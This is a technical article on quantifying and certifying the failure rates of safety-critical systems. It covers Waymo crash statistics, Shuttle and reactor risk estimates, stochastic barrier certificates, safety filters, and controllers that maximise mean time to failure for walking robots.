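Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles record is long enough so far to show a reduction. Waymo's cars drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles without such a crash. The rule of three gives an upper limit on their crash rate of 0.045 per million miles, against 0.15 for human drivers, which supports a reduction of at least 70%. In Atlanta, they drove 8.6 million miles without one, which gives an upper limit of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22.

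Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human fleet used for comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap in accidents may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. It also reports a warning from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that dashboards of combined figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases.

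Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study, in which Waymo took part, of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

The correction for unreported crashes matters more. Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes for unreported crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.

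The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

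The 68% reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76% through chance alone, given 64 crashes. That range does not cover mistakes in judging the reports, which are subjective. The result also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

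Together, the studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The conclusion covers city streets without snow. It also covers a mixture of software versions, because Waymo combines the miles of all its releases. It does not extend to other companies, because Waymo was the only one whose published mileage let Teoh and colleagues calculate a rate.

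### Self-driving cars and deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare them separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would be just short of their 275 million miles. A single death would raise the upper limit to 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

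If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a record of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would reach 580 million in early 2028. New software, or a move onto freeways, would make the earlier miles less relevant.

Extrapolating from injuries to deaths is unreliable. Among human drivers in Waymo's comparison, there is one crash with serious injury or death for every 18 crashes with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, and there were 3. The extrapolation overestimated serious crashes in this case, but it would underestimate them if the system had an unusual kind of failure that was rare and deadly.

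### Predicted and observed rates

The Space Shuttle is a well-known case in which experience contradicted a predicted failure rate. Challenger was lost in 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman later wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the loss could only show that the chance was below about 1 in 8, so they did not support the managers' figure.

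By the end of the program, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39%.

Predictions for nuclear reactors are harder to judge. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, so about 0.7 core melts would be expected at that rate. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted the cores of five reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered only two American reactor designs, and three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

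At Fukushima, a single tsunami cut off the power needed to cool three of the reactors. If the reactors' failures were independent, the chance of all three melting down in a given year would be the cube of the study's estimate for one reactor, or about 10⁻¹³.

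## Controller certificates that bound the chance or the time of failure

Engineers cannot establish a very low failure rate from tests and service records before a system enters service. If they can model how the controlled system moves and what disturbs it, they can instead try to prove a limit on its failure rate from the model. The usual tool is a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is low at the start, high at failure, and grows slowly on average.

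### Two bounds from one function

A barrier certificate $B$ gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- $B(x)$ is never negative.
- $B(x)$ is at least 1 in every failed state.
- From any safe state $x$, one step of operation raises $B$ by at most $c$ on average. If $x'$ is the next state, then $E[B(x')] \le B(x) + c$.

Now follow the system from a starting state $x_0$ until it fails or completes $N$ steps, whichever comes first. If $T$ is the step at which it fails, it runs for $\min(T, N)$ steps, and each of them adds at most $c$ to $B$ on average. The average value of $B$ at the end is therefore at most $B(x_0) + c\,E[\min(T,N)]$. But $B$ is at least 1 in the runs that ended in failure and at least 0 in the others, so its average at the end is at least the chance of failure. This gives

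$$P(T \le N) \;\le\; B(x_0) + c\,E[\min(T,N)].$$

Since $\min(T,N)$ is never more than $N$, the chance of failure within $N$ steps is at most

$$B(x_0) + cN.$$

If failure is certain eventually, the left side of the first inequality approaches 1 as $N$ grows, and $E[\min(T,N)]$ approaches the mean time to failure. Therefore

$$\text{MTTF} \;\ge\; \frac{1 - B(x_0)}{c}.$$

If failure is not certain, the mean time to failure is infinite and the inequality holds anyway.

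If $B(x_0)$ is 0.01 and $c$ is one in a million, the chance of failure within 10,000 steps is at most 2%, and the system lasts at least 990,000 steps on average. If someone restarts it from $x_0$ after every failure, it fails at most about 1.01 times per million steps in the long run. So $c$ works as a certified failure rate, and $B(x_0)$ is a one-time allowance for early failures caused by the starting state.

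The growth term is essential for systems that are certain to fail eventually. Xue (2023), in *A New Framework for Bounding Reachability Probabilities of Continuous-time Stochastic Systems*, traces barrier certificates back to versions in which $B$ could not grow on average. With $c = 0$, the first bound caps the probability of ever failing at $B(x_0)$. If that probability is 1, $B(x_0)$ must be at least 1.

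### A certificate for the lane-keeping vehicle

The lane-keeping vehicle shows how much the choice of $B$ matters. Its steering corrects deviations at a rate of 1 per second, so a controller that runs 50 steps a second multiplies a deviation $x$ by $\rho = e^{-0.02}$, or 0.980, in each step. Distances are measured in units of $s$, the vehicle's typical wobble, so the noise in each step has a variance of $1 - \rho^2 = 0.0392$. The vehicle is safe while $|x|$ is below the margin $a$.

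The simplest certificate is $B(x) = x^2/a^2$. Its average after one step is

$$E[B(x')] = \frac{\rho^2 x^2 + 0.0392}{a^2} \;\le\; B(x) + \frac{0.0392}{a^2}.$$

With a margin of 4, $c$ is 0.00245, so a vehicle that starts in the center lasts at least 408 steps, or 8 seconds, on average. The true average is more than 15 minutes.

The bound is poor because $c$ has to cover the growth of $B$ in every safe state, including the center of the lane. There the steering has nothing to correct, and noise raises $x^2$ as fast as it would without steering. Eight seconds is about how long a vehicle with no steering would last.

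A better certificate is nearly flat around the center and rises steeply near the edge, such as

$$B(x) = e^{\beta(x^2 - a^2)}$$

for some $\beta$ below one half. If the noise is Gaussian, its average after one step is

$$E[B(x')] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,\exp\!\left(\beta\Big(\frac{\rho^2x^2}{D} - a^2\Big)\right), \qquad D = 1 - 2\beta(1-\rho^2).$$

With a margin of 4 and $\beta = 0.4$, the largest average growth from any safe state is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per step, about 70 times lower than before. The table compares the two certificates' guaranteed mean times to failure with the value from the earlier formula. For margins of 6 and 8, the exponential certificate uses $\beta = 0.43$ and $\beta = 0.445$.

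| Margin | Quadratic certificate | Exponential certificate | Calculated MTTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| 6 | 18 seconds | 680 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 8 | 33 seconds | 150 million hours | 3.4 billion hours |

The certificates cover only exits visible at one of the 50 steps per second, but the last column also counts exits between steps. Without those, its figures would be roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times higher, so the certificates are somewhat looser than the table suggests.

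If the mean time to failure is finite and has a largest value, there is always a certificate that gives it exactly. Let $m(x)$ be the expected number of steps to failure from state $x$, and let $M$ be its largest value. Then $B(x) = 1 - m(x)/M$ meets all three conditions with $c = 1/M$, because $m$ falls by one on average at each step before failure. The resulting bound is exactly $m(x_0)$, so the looseness in the table comes from the choice of $B$, not from the inequality. But constructing this certificate requires knowing $m$, the quantity to be bounded.

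Xue reaches a similar conclusion about the chance of failure within a fixed time. In continuous time, that chance solves a differential equation, and one kind of barrier function satisfies the same equation with "equals" replaced by "at most". The bound tightens as the function comes closer to satisfying the equation exactly.

### A budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A controller that runs 50 steps a second completes 180,000 steps an hour, so its budget is

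$$\frac{10^{-9}}{180{,}000} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-15} \text{ per step}.$$

For a margin of 8, the exponential certificate has a $c$ of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, or 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is nearly seven times the limit, although the calculated failure rate, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is below it. Widening the lane slightly solves this. The vehicle needs a margin of about 7.85 to meet the limit, and the certificate can prove that it does so at a margin of about 8.3. Because the time to failure grows so steeply with the margin, a certificate that is loose by a factor of ten or more requires only about 5% extra width. With the quadratic certificate, the margin would have to be 2.7 million.

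The numbers above came from a formula, but for most systems a computer has to search for $B$. A common method restricts $B$ to polynomials and requires certain expressions to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. The solvers use floating-point arithmetic and usually leave errors of around 10⁻⁸ in the conditions. With an error of that size in the growth condition, the true $c$ could be higher by 10⁻⁸, which adds 0.0018 per hour, nearly two million times the limit. Engineers who want to claim 10⁻⁹ per hour have to check the finished polynomial again with exact arithmetic or arithmetic that tracks rounding errors.

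The noise model is a harder problem, because more computation cannot correct it. Suppose that in one step out of 10¹², a gust throws the vehicle out of its lane. This would happen about once in 630 years of driving, so nobody would find it in a test. It would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 180 times the limit, and a certificate that assumes Gaussian noise of the usual size would not account for it.

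A certificate can also be far more sensitive to errors in the noise estimate than the system it describes. If the wobble is 10% larger than the designer thought, the vehicle with a margin of 8 still lasts about 15 million hours on average. But the largest growth per step in the exponential certificate jumps from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 0.12, because $\beta = 0.445$ is too steep for the stronger noise, and the guaranteed mean time to failure drops to eight steps. A designer who allows for 10% more noise from the beginning and picks a lower $\beta$ can still prove a mean time to failure of about a million hours in that case. Such an allowance is probably more useful than a tight bound for one exact noise level.

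A certified failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is therefore credible for the model once someone has checked the arithmetic, but for a real vehicle it is no better supported than the probabilities the noise model assigns to events that happen once in centuries.

### Safety filters

A certificate can also tell a controller what to do. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. A safety filter takes the command that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible, so that the next state satisfies

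$$E[h(x')] \ge \alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. The filter lets the system approach the edge of the safe set, but only gradually.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* proves that if this condition holds and $h$ is never more than $M$, then

$$P(T \le K) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

The proof there uses Ville's inequality, a theorem about random processes, but a shorter induction on $K$ also shows that the chance of surviving $K$ steps from $x$ is at least $\alpha^K h(x)/M$. The bound holds for $K = 0$ because $h(x)/M$ is at most 1. To survive $K+1$ steps, the system must land in a safe state $x'$ and then survive $K$ more. By the bound for $K$ steps, the chance of this is at least $\alpha^K/M$ times the average of $h(x')$, with unsafe states counted as zero. Because $h$ is negative in unsafe states, counting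 them as zero can only raise the average, so it is at least $E[h(x')]$, which is at least $\alpha h(x)$. The chance of surviving $K+1$ steps is therefore at least $\alpha^{K+1}h(x)/M$.

The function $1 - h/M$ is also an ordinary barrier certificate with $c = 1 - \alpha$, so the two bounds can be compared directly. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.999 and the system starts where $h$ is highest. After 10 steps, the earlier bound, $B(x_0) + cN$, is 1% and the new one is 0.996%. After 1,000 steps, the earlier bound has reached 100% and gives no information, while the new one is 63%. The multiplicative condition therefore gives a tighter bound on long missions with a large chance of failure, but makes almost no difference when the chance is small enough to be acceptable. Both bounds guarantee the same mean time to failure.

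Many filters evaluate $h$ at the expected next state, which is easier than averaging $h$ over the possible next states. This overestimates safety when $h$ curves downward. For example, if $h(x) = 1 - x^2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the expected next state is $x = 0$, then $h$ is 1 at that state but its average is $1 - \sigma^2$. The same paper corrects the difference by adding a margin to the condition. The margin depends on how sharply $h$ curves and on the variance of the noise, and in this example it is exactly $\sigma^2$.

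### Where the bounds are tight and where they are loose

The paper tests its bound on a one-variable system that is safe between −1 and 1 and drifts two units to the right in each step if nothing stops it. The filter's condition allows the expected next position to be at most $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$ times as far from the center as the current position, and the filter keeps it at that limit. The average of $h$ then shrinks by exactly the factor $\alpha = 1 - \sigma^2$ in each step. For weak noise, the true failure rate is the same as the certified one, and the true chance of survival is only about 1.2 times the guaranteed one. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the bound guarantees a mean time to failure of 100 steps, and the true figure is roughly 135.

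The bound is much looser for a point mass that an ordinary controller drives toward the wall of a square room. In 500 simulated runs, the mass left the square less often, and by smaller distances, with a filter that accounted for the noise than with one that ignored it. But *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* describes the bound as "quite conservative" compared with the simulated failures.

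The two examples differ because the bound has to hold for every system that satisfies the condition, including the worst one. The first system only just satisfies the condition, so it is close to the worst case. A system that usually does better than the condition requires, or whose noise is small compared with its distance from the edge, will fail much less often than the bound allows.

For the same reason, a different function of $h$ can give a much better bound for the same controller. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, prove that any non-negative function that decreases with $h$ can serve as the certificate if its average does not grow. The two bounds above come from straight-line functions, and Fushimi and colleagues look for curved ones. The change from $x^2$ to an exponential in the lane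 example is of this kind. In practice the choice is limited, because the filter must compute the function's average at every step and few curved functions have averages that are easy to compute.

### Using the size of the noise

The bounds so far use only averages. Most of the proofs rely on Ville's inequality, which applies to supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value. If such a quantity is never negative and starts at 1, the chance that it ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%. One example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavorable games and never borrows. The 1% is right for a gambler who bets everything on long odds but far too high for one who bets a penny at a time for an hour, because the inequality doesn't account for the size of the bets.

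Safety filters have the same problem. A system without noise that satisfies $h(x') \ge \alpha h(x)$ never fails, but the multiplicative bound still allows its chance of failure to grow toward 100%.

Jang and Kim, in *Upper Bound on Escape Probability for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, add a limit on the variance of $h$ in each step. They build a supermartingale from a squared distance, so the variance appears in the bound. As the noise goes to zero, their guaranteed chance of survival approaches 100%. The method also works when $h$ has no upper limit, for example when it is the distance to an obstacle in an open field.

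They compare their bound with the multiplicative one on a system that starts at 5 and moves to

$$x' = 0.9x + 0.5 \pm 1,$$

with a coin toss for the sign. It fails when $x$ falls below zero. Failure is impossible in the first six steps, because even six minuses in a row leave $x$ above zero. At the seventh step, only seven minuses in a row cause it, which has a chance of 1 in 128. The multiplicative bound requires a maximum for $h$, which Jang and Kim set to 10. Their published formulas give these limits on the chance of failure within seven steps:

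| Method | Chance of failure within seven steps |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative bound | at most 71% |
| Jang and Kim's bound, with its free parameter at the best value | at most 21% |
| True chance | 0.8% |

The multiplicative bound is already 50% before the system moves, because the system begins halfway to the maximum of $h$. Jang and Kim's bound is less than a third as large, but still about 27 times too high. They ran 10,000 simulations of the same system and also concluded that "significant conservativeness remains".

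Cosner, Culbertson and Ames use a stronger result, Freedman's inequality, in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. Suppose that a random sum has an expected change of zero in each step, that no step raises it by more than 1, and that the variances of the steps add up to at most $V$. The chance that the sum ever reaches $r$ is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2(V+r)}\right).$$

With $V = 1$ and $r = 20$, this bound is about 0.007%. A bound that uses the variance but not the limit on each step gives 0.25%, about 34 times as much. The improvement grows quickly with the margin, since the exponential falls faster than any power of $r$. The tighter bound requires a limit on each step, which Gaussian noise does not have, so the designer has to find a function $h$ whose change in one step is bounded even when the disturbance is not.

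### Safe at each step, unsafe over the mission

Many controllers use a chance constraint instead of a certificate. At each step they choose a command for which the chance of leaving the safe set in the next step is at most $p$. This risk accumulates over steps, even when $p$ is small. If the chance equals a $p$ of 0.1% at every step, a system running at 50 steps a second has a 5% chance of staying in the safe set for one minute.

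If the constraint held at every step, the chance of failure within $N$ steps would be at most $1 - (1-p)^N$, so engineers could choose $p$ to suit the mission. But the constraint applies only to the next step and does not ensure that the controller can meet it again afterwards. For example, a drone flying toward a wall can have almost no chance of hitting it in each successive fiftieth of a second until it is too close to stop and no command meets the constraint. A certificate avoids this because its condition covers every safe state. To use a chance constraint in the same way, engineers have to show that the controller can meet it from every state it can reach.

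Some constraints instead limit the chance, calculated in advance, that the system is outside the safe set at a given moment. They guarantee even less about a whole mission. If the lane-keeping vehicle could return after leaving its lane, it would be outside a margin of 4 only 0.006% of the time, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.01% at every moment. But it leaves the lane about once every 16 minutes on average, and its chance of leaving at least once in an hour is about 97%.

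The same difference appears in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* by Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, which uses certificates whose expected value must shrink at a rate that may change with time. The resulting bound on the chance of being in an unsafe state at time $t$ falls exponentially as $t$ grows. This decay does not improve the bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state at some point during the mission, because that bound has to use the highest value of the first one, which is its value at the start.

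Their method finds the controller and the certificate together. They test it on three examples with two variables each. The guaranteed chance of failure is at most 5% over 10 units of time in the first two and at most 25% over 5 units in the third. They show 20 simulated runs for each example but no simulated failure rates, so it is unclear how tight the guarantees are. The guarantees are also far weaker than aviation requires. If the unit of time were a second, a 5% chance of failure in 10 seconds would allow about 18 failures an hour.

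### Certificates and grids

Engineers call a grid of states like the one Byl and Tedrake used for their walkers a finite abstraction. On its own it gives only an estimate, because states in the same cell do not all behave alike. To get a guarantee, engineers calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from any state in one cell to each other cell, and assume the worst combination. A finer grid brings the guarantee closer to the true value, but if $B$ has the wrong shape, a certificate can stay loose however much computing time is available.

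Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and one with six has 10¹². A polynomial certificate of degree 8, the degree that Ghanbarpour and colleagues use, has only 45 coefficients for two variables and 3,003 for six, though the work of finding them also grows quickly. For one or two variables, a grid is probably the better choice. It can also provide a good certificate, because a table of expected times to failure from each cell is close to the perfect $B$.

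For complicated machines, engineers usually simplify the model first. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* applies its filter to a simulated four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, walking along a path 7 meters long and 1 meter wide. The filter uses only the robot's position and heading, and treats everything this model leaves out as noise. In 50 trials with each controller, the robot stepped off the path least often and by the smallest distances when the filter allowed for noise.

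### What every certificate assumes

Each proof assumes that the model of the motion is correct. In the robot example, the model's errors are counted as part of the noise, which the proof assumes is independent from one step to the next. Independence is doubtful for a walking robot, because errors from its gait probably repeat with every stride. A run of errors in the same direction can push the robot off the path much sooner than independent errors of the same size.

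The proofs also assume that the noise distribution is known, but the paper estimated the robot's noise from 15 minutes of walking. By the rule of three, a kind of disturbance that never appeared in those 15 minutes could still occur up to 12 times an hour. That is enough data to design a useful filter but far too little to certify a low failure rate. The paper suggests future work on guarantees that hold for a whole family of possible noise distributions.

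Most certificates assume that the controller has the exact state. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle's position sensor freezes while reading the center of the lane. The controller then makes no corrections, and the vehicle leaves its lane after about half a minute on average, even with a margin of 8. If the sensor freezes this way once in 100,000 hours, the vehicle's failure rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the certificate may guarantee a lower rate with a working sensor. A fault tree could combine the certified rate with the rate of sensor failures.

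Feng, An and Xu, in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, relax the assumption about the state, since their observations during operation show only that it lies within some region. They use one function to find an upper limit $p$ on the chance that the system both produces these observations and fails, and another to find a lower limit $q$ on the chance that it produces them. Given the observations, the chance of failure is at most $p/q$.

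The bound weakens when the observations are unusual. If $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is 0.9, the chance of failure is at most about one in a million. If $q$ is one in 10,000, the chance could be as high as 1%. An unusual observation may mean that the system is in a dangerous state or that the model is wrong. The method does not distinguish the two because it takes the dynamics and the noise as known.

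## Designing a controller to fail as late as possible

A certificate bounds how often a given controller can fail. With the same kind of model, engineers can also search for the controller that fails least, and the MTTF is a natural quantity to maximize. Suppose the controller earns one point for every step until the system fails. Its total score is the system's lifetime in steps, and its average score is the MTTF. Control theorists call the average future score from a state the value of that state, so the MTTF is a value function, and the standard methods for maximizing value functions apply.

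For a fixed controller, a set of linear equations gives the expected number of steps $m_i$ from each state $i$. Now let the controller choose an action $a$, which takes the system from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $P_{ij}(a)$. The longest achievable expected lifetimes satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$m_i = \max_a\Big(1 + \sum_{j \text{ not fallen}} P_{ij}(a)\, m_j\Big).$$

The best action depends only on the current state, so the finished controller is a table with one action for each state.

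### A limping robot

An invented robot shows how to solve the equation. On each step, a steady robot has one chance in 1,000 of starting to limp, and it never falls directly. A limping robot has two options. It can limp on, which ends in a fall 1% of the time and otherwise leaves it limping. Or it can try to recover, which ends in a fall 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it steady. If $m_S$ and $m_L$ are the expected numbers of steps from the steady and limping states,

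$$m_S = 1 + 0.999\,m_S + 0.001\,m_L, \qquad m_L = \max(1 + 0.99\,m_L,\; 1 + 0.9\,m_S).$$

The first guess is that the robot should always limp on, which gives $m_L = 100$ and $m_S = 1{,}100$. With these values, one attempt to recover would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1,100 = 991 steps, far more than 100, so the next guess is that the robot should always try to recover. Solving again gives $m_L = 9{,}010$ and $m_S = 10{,}010$. Limping for one more step before trying to recover would be worth only 8,921 steps, less than 9,010, so no change helps and the equation is solved. The robot should accept a 10% chance of falling now because a steady robot lasts so much longer.

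### When there is a deadline

Suppose instead that the robot only has to survive until a fixed time. Let $W_i(k)$ be the best achievable chance of surviving $k$ more steps from state $i$. It satisfies a similar equation,

$$W_i(k) = \max_a \sum_{j \text{ not fallen}} P_{ij}(a)\, W_j(k-1), \qquad W_i(0) = 1,$$

which a computer solves by working backward from the deadline. The best action now depends on the time left as well as the state. For the limping robot:

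| Steps left | Chance of surviving if it limps to the end | If it tries to recover now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 89.2% |

With ten or fewer steps left in the mission, the robot should keep limping, but a controller that maximizes the MTTF would still try to recover, even on the last step. In longer missions, maximizing the MTTF and maximizing the chance of finishing the mission lead to the same choice until near the end.

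The disagreement is larger when recovery is unlikely. If 90% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, a limping robot that tried to recover would still have an MTTF of 112 steps, compared with 100 if it kept limping, because the few robots that recover last so long. On a 200-step mission, though, it would succeed 13% of the time if it kept limping and less than 10% if it tried to recover. A designer who maximizes the MTTF should therefore also check the chance of surviving a typical mission.

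A designer can also choose a period $T$ and a probability $p$ in advance, and accept any controller that keeps the system from failing for at least $T$ with probability at least $p$. *Domain Recurrence and Probabilistic Analysis of Residence Time of Stochastic Systems* (2018) takes this approach and gives conditions under which such a controller exists for every pair of $T$ and $p$. In practice, the strength of the motors limits which pairs are achievable.

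### Discounting shortens the view

Many algorithms multiply each future point by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay, which keeps the values finite even if the system might never fail. The average discounted score is

$$E\big[1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big] = \frac{1 - E[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}.$$

This equals the average number of steps completed on a mission that continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, which lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average if nothing fails. *Optimal strategies for the growth of dual-seeded lattice structures* (2025) uses the same relation for the opposite aim of reaching a target state soon. It finds that when the discount factor is close to 1, the best policy minimizes the time to reach that state.

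With a discount factor of 0.9, the average mission lasts ten steps, which is too short for a limping robot to benefit from trying to recover. Limping on scores 9.17 and trying to recover scores 9.09, so the robot limps until it falls. Its MTTF from the steady state is then 1,100 steps, compared with 10,010 if it tried to recover. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy is to try to recover.

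### A walker with a motor

Byl and Tedrake solved the Bellman equation for a compass gait walker with a motor at the hip and a push-off of fixed strength at each step. The walker has the same mass distribution as their less stable passive walker. Once per step, the controller chooses a target angle between the legs from 11 values between 15 and 40 degrees. Its table covers 19,000 combinations of the height difference between the feet, their distance apart and the speeds of the two legs.

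The height of each new foothold is random. A "blind" controller is given only the spread of the heights, while one with lookahead is also given the height of the next foothold. With lookahead, the controller can take a shorter step uphill, which loses less energy, and a longer one downhill. The table gives the MTTF in steps for two levels of roughness, measured by the standard deviation of the height change per step. The passive walker had no motor, so Byl and Tedrake tested it on ground that sloped down by 4 degrees on average.

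| Roughness | Passive walker, downhill | Blind controller | One step of lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 9.3 | about 10,000 | over a billion |
| 1 cm | not given | 76 | 12,000 |

Knowing one foothold in advance multiplies the MTTF by about 160 on the rougher ground. Byl and Tedrake give no MTTF for a controller designed for even ground and then tested on rough ground, so we can't tell from these numbers how much it helps to allow for noise in the design. The numbers also come from simulations in which the next foothold has the same height wherever the foot lands, unlike on real terrain. Byl and Tedrake used a discount factor of 0.9, so their controllers only approximately maximize the MTTF. The loss is probably small for a walker whose starting state stops affecting its motion within a few steps.

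Another of Byl and Tedrake's experiments shows why the value function matters. They took a 7-meter stretch of ground that repeats forever and exaggerated its bumps until a controller given the whole terrain could barely keep walking, at which point the highest and lowest points were 19 cm apart. A controller given the terrain only one step ahead also walked continuously, provided it scored each possible landing by the walker's expected lifetime from there on random ground. When Byl and Tedrake replaced those lifetimes with zeros, the controller accounted only for whether the next step would succeed, and it walked badly. A chance constraint on the next step alone also ignores how long the walker will last after that step.

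### Reliability, speed and energy

The two-legged robot in Saglam and Byl's *Quantifying and Optimizing Robustness of Bipedal Walking Gaits on Rough Terrain* has ten state variables, which makes a grid over all states impractical. The robot visits only a small part of that state space, so Saglam and Byl build the grid as they go. They start from one state in the normal gait, simulate a step on each of many slopes, and add every landing state that is far enough from those already in the grid. They repeat this from each added state until no new ones appear. This makes the MTTF quick enough to compute that a search algorithm can try many versions of a gait.

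One version of the controller uses the least energy on flat ground at 0.8 meters per second, another uses the least energy per meter at any speed, and a third has the highest MTTF on slopes that vary with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The third walks much like the first. Most of its joint-movement parameters differ from the first's by less than 0.07 radians (4 degrees), but it corrects position errors about 70% more strongly and speed errors three times as strongly.

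Saglam and Byl report dramatic gains in robustness from this kind of tuning. Part of the gain may come from tuning the corrections at all, because the method behind the two flat-ground gaits specifies only the motion, and Saglam and Byl themselves chose how strong the corrections for those gaits would be.

Such a search needs a moderate noise level. If the ground is too smooth, the MTTF exceeds the numerical ceiling near $10^{14}$ steps, and if it is too rough, every gait does badly and the differences between gaits disappear.

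Saglam (2015), in *Tractable Quantification of Metastability for Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, argues that speed and energy use mean little if the robot is likely to fall within several steps, so he makes the robot reliable first and then adds the other goals to the objective. One way to add them is to change the controller's reward for each step. Byl and Tedrake point out that if the reward is the step's duration or length, the expected total is the expected time or distance before a fall. Suppose a long stride covers 0.6 meters and leads to a fall once in 10,000 steps, while a short stride covers 0.4 meters and leads to a fall once in 14,000 steps. The short stride lasts more steps on average, but the long one covers more distance before a fall, 6 km against 5.6 km.

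### Raising the exponent when noise is weak

When noise is weak, $Q^*$, the lowest quasi-potential on the edge of the safe set, sets the exponent in the MTTF, so a designer can maximize $Q^*$ instead of solving the Bellman equation. Meerkov and Runolfsson developed this approach, called residence-time control.

The strongest correction does not always give the largest exponent. The lane-keeping vehicle with a margin of 4 has an MTTF of about 16 minutes when it corrects deviations at a rate of $\theta = 1$ per second, and about 270 hours at $\theta = 2$. Suppose its tires skid when the steering requires a sideways speed above 8 times the original wobble per second. The steering reaches this limit at the edge of the lane when $\theta = 2$, but halfway to the edge when $\theta = 4$. At $\theta = 4$ the vehicle therefore fails at half the distance, and its MTTF drops to about 4 minutes.

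*Optimal residence time control for stochastically perturbed prescription opioid epidemic models* (2018) applies the approach to a model population, which the controller keeps near a state without addiction. The controlled system's logarithmic residence time, which is used in place of the exponent, is about 2.48. One simulated population left the safe region after about 781 units of time, but a single run is not enough to estimate a mean.

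The exponent doesn't reflect how soon a failure comes. Dupuis and McEneaney studied risk-sensitive criteria, which give early exits more weight. A simple example minimizes the average of $e^{-\kappa T}$, which is the discounted score again with $\gamma = e^{-\kappa}$. If $\kappa = k/\sigma^2$, an exit path with action $I$ that takes time $t$ contributes roughly $e^{-(I + kt)/\sigma^2}$. The designer then has to guard against the path with the smallest $I + kt$, so a fast exit path is more dangerous than a slow one with the same action.

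In *Controlling mean exit time of stochastic dynamical systems*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2022) aim for a chosen mean exit time instead of the longest one. They split the system's natural motion into a part that moves straight down the quasi-potential and a part that circulates at right angles to it. Their controller adds a push of $c$ times the gradient of the quasi-potential. This leaves the most likely exit path unchanged and multiplies the quasi-potential by $1 - 2c$, so a negative $c$ deepens the well.

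To find the quasi-potential, they train a small neural network to satisfy the differential equation that defines it. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies that equation, so they add data from simulated exit paths to rule it out.

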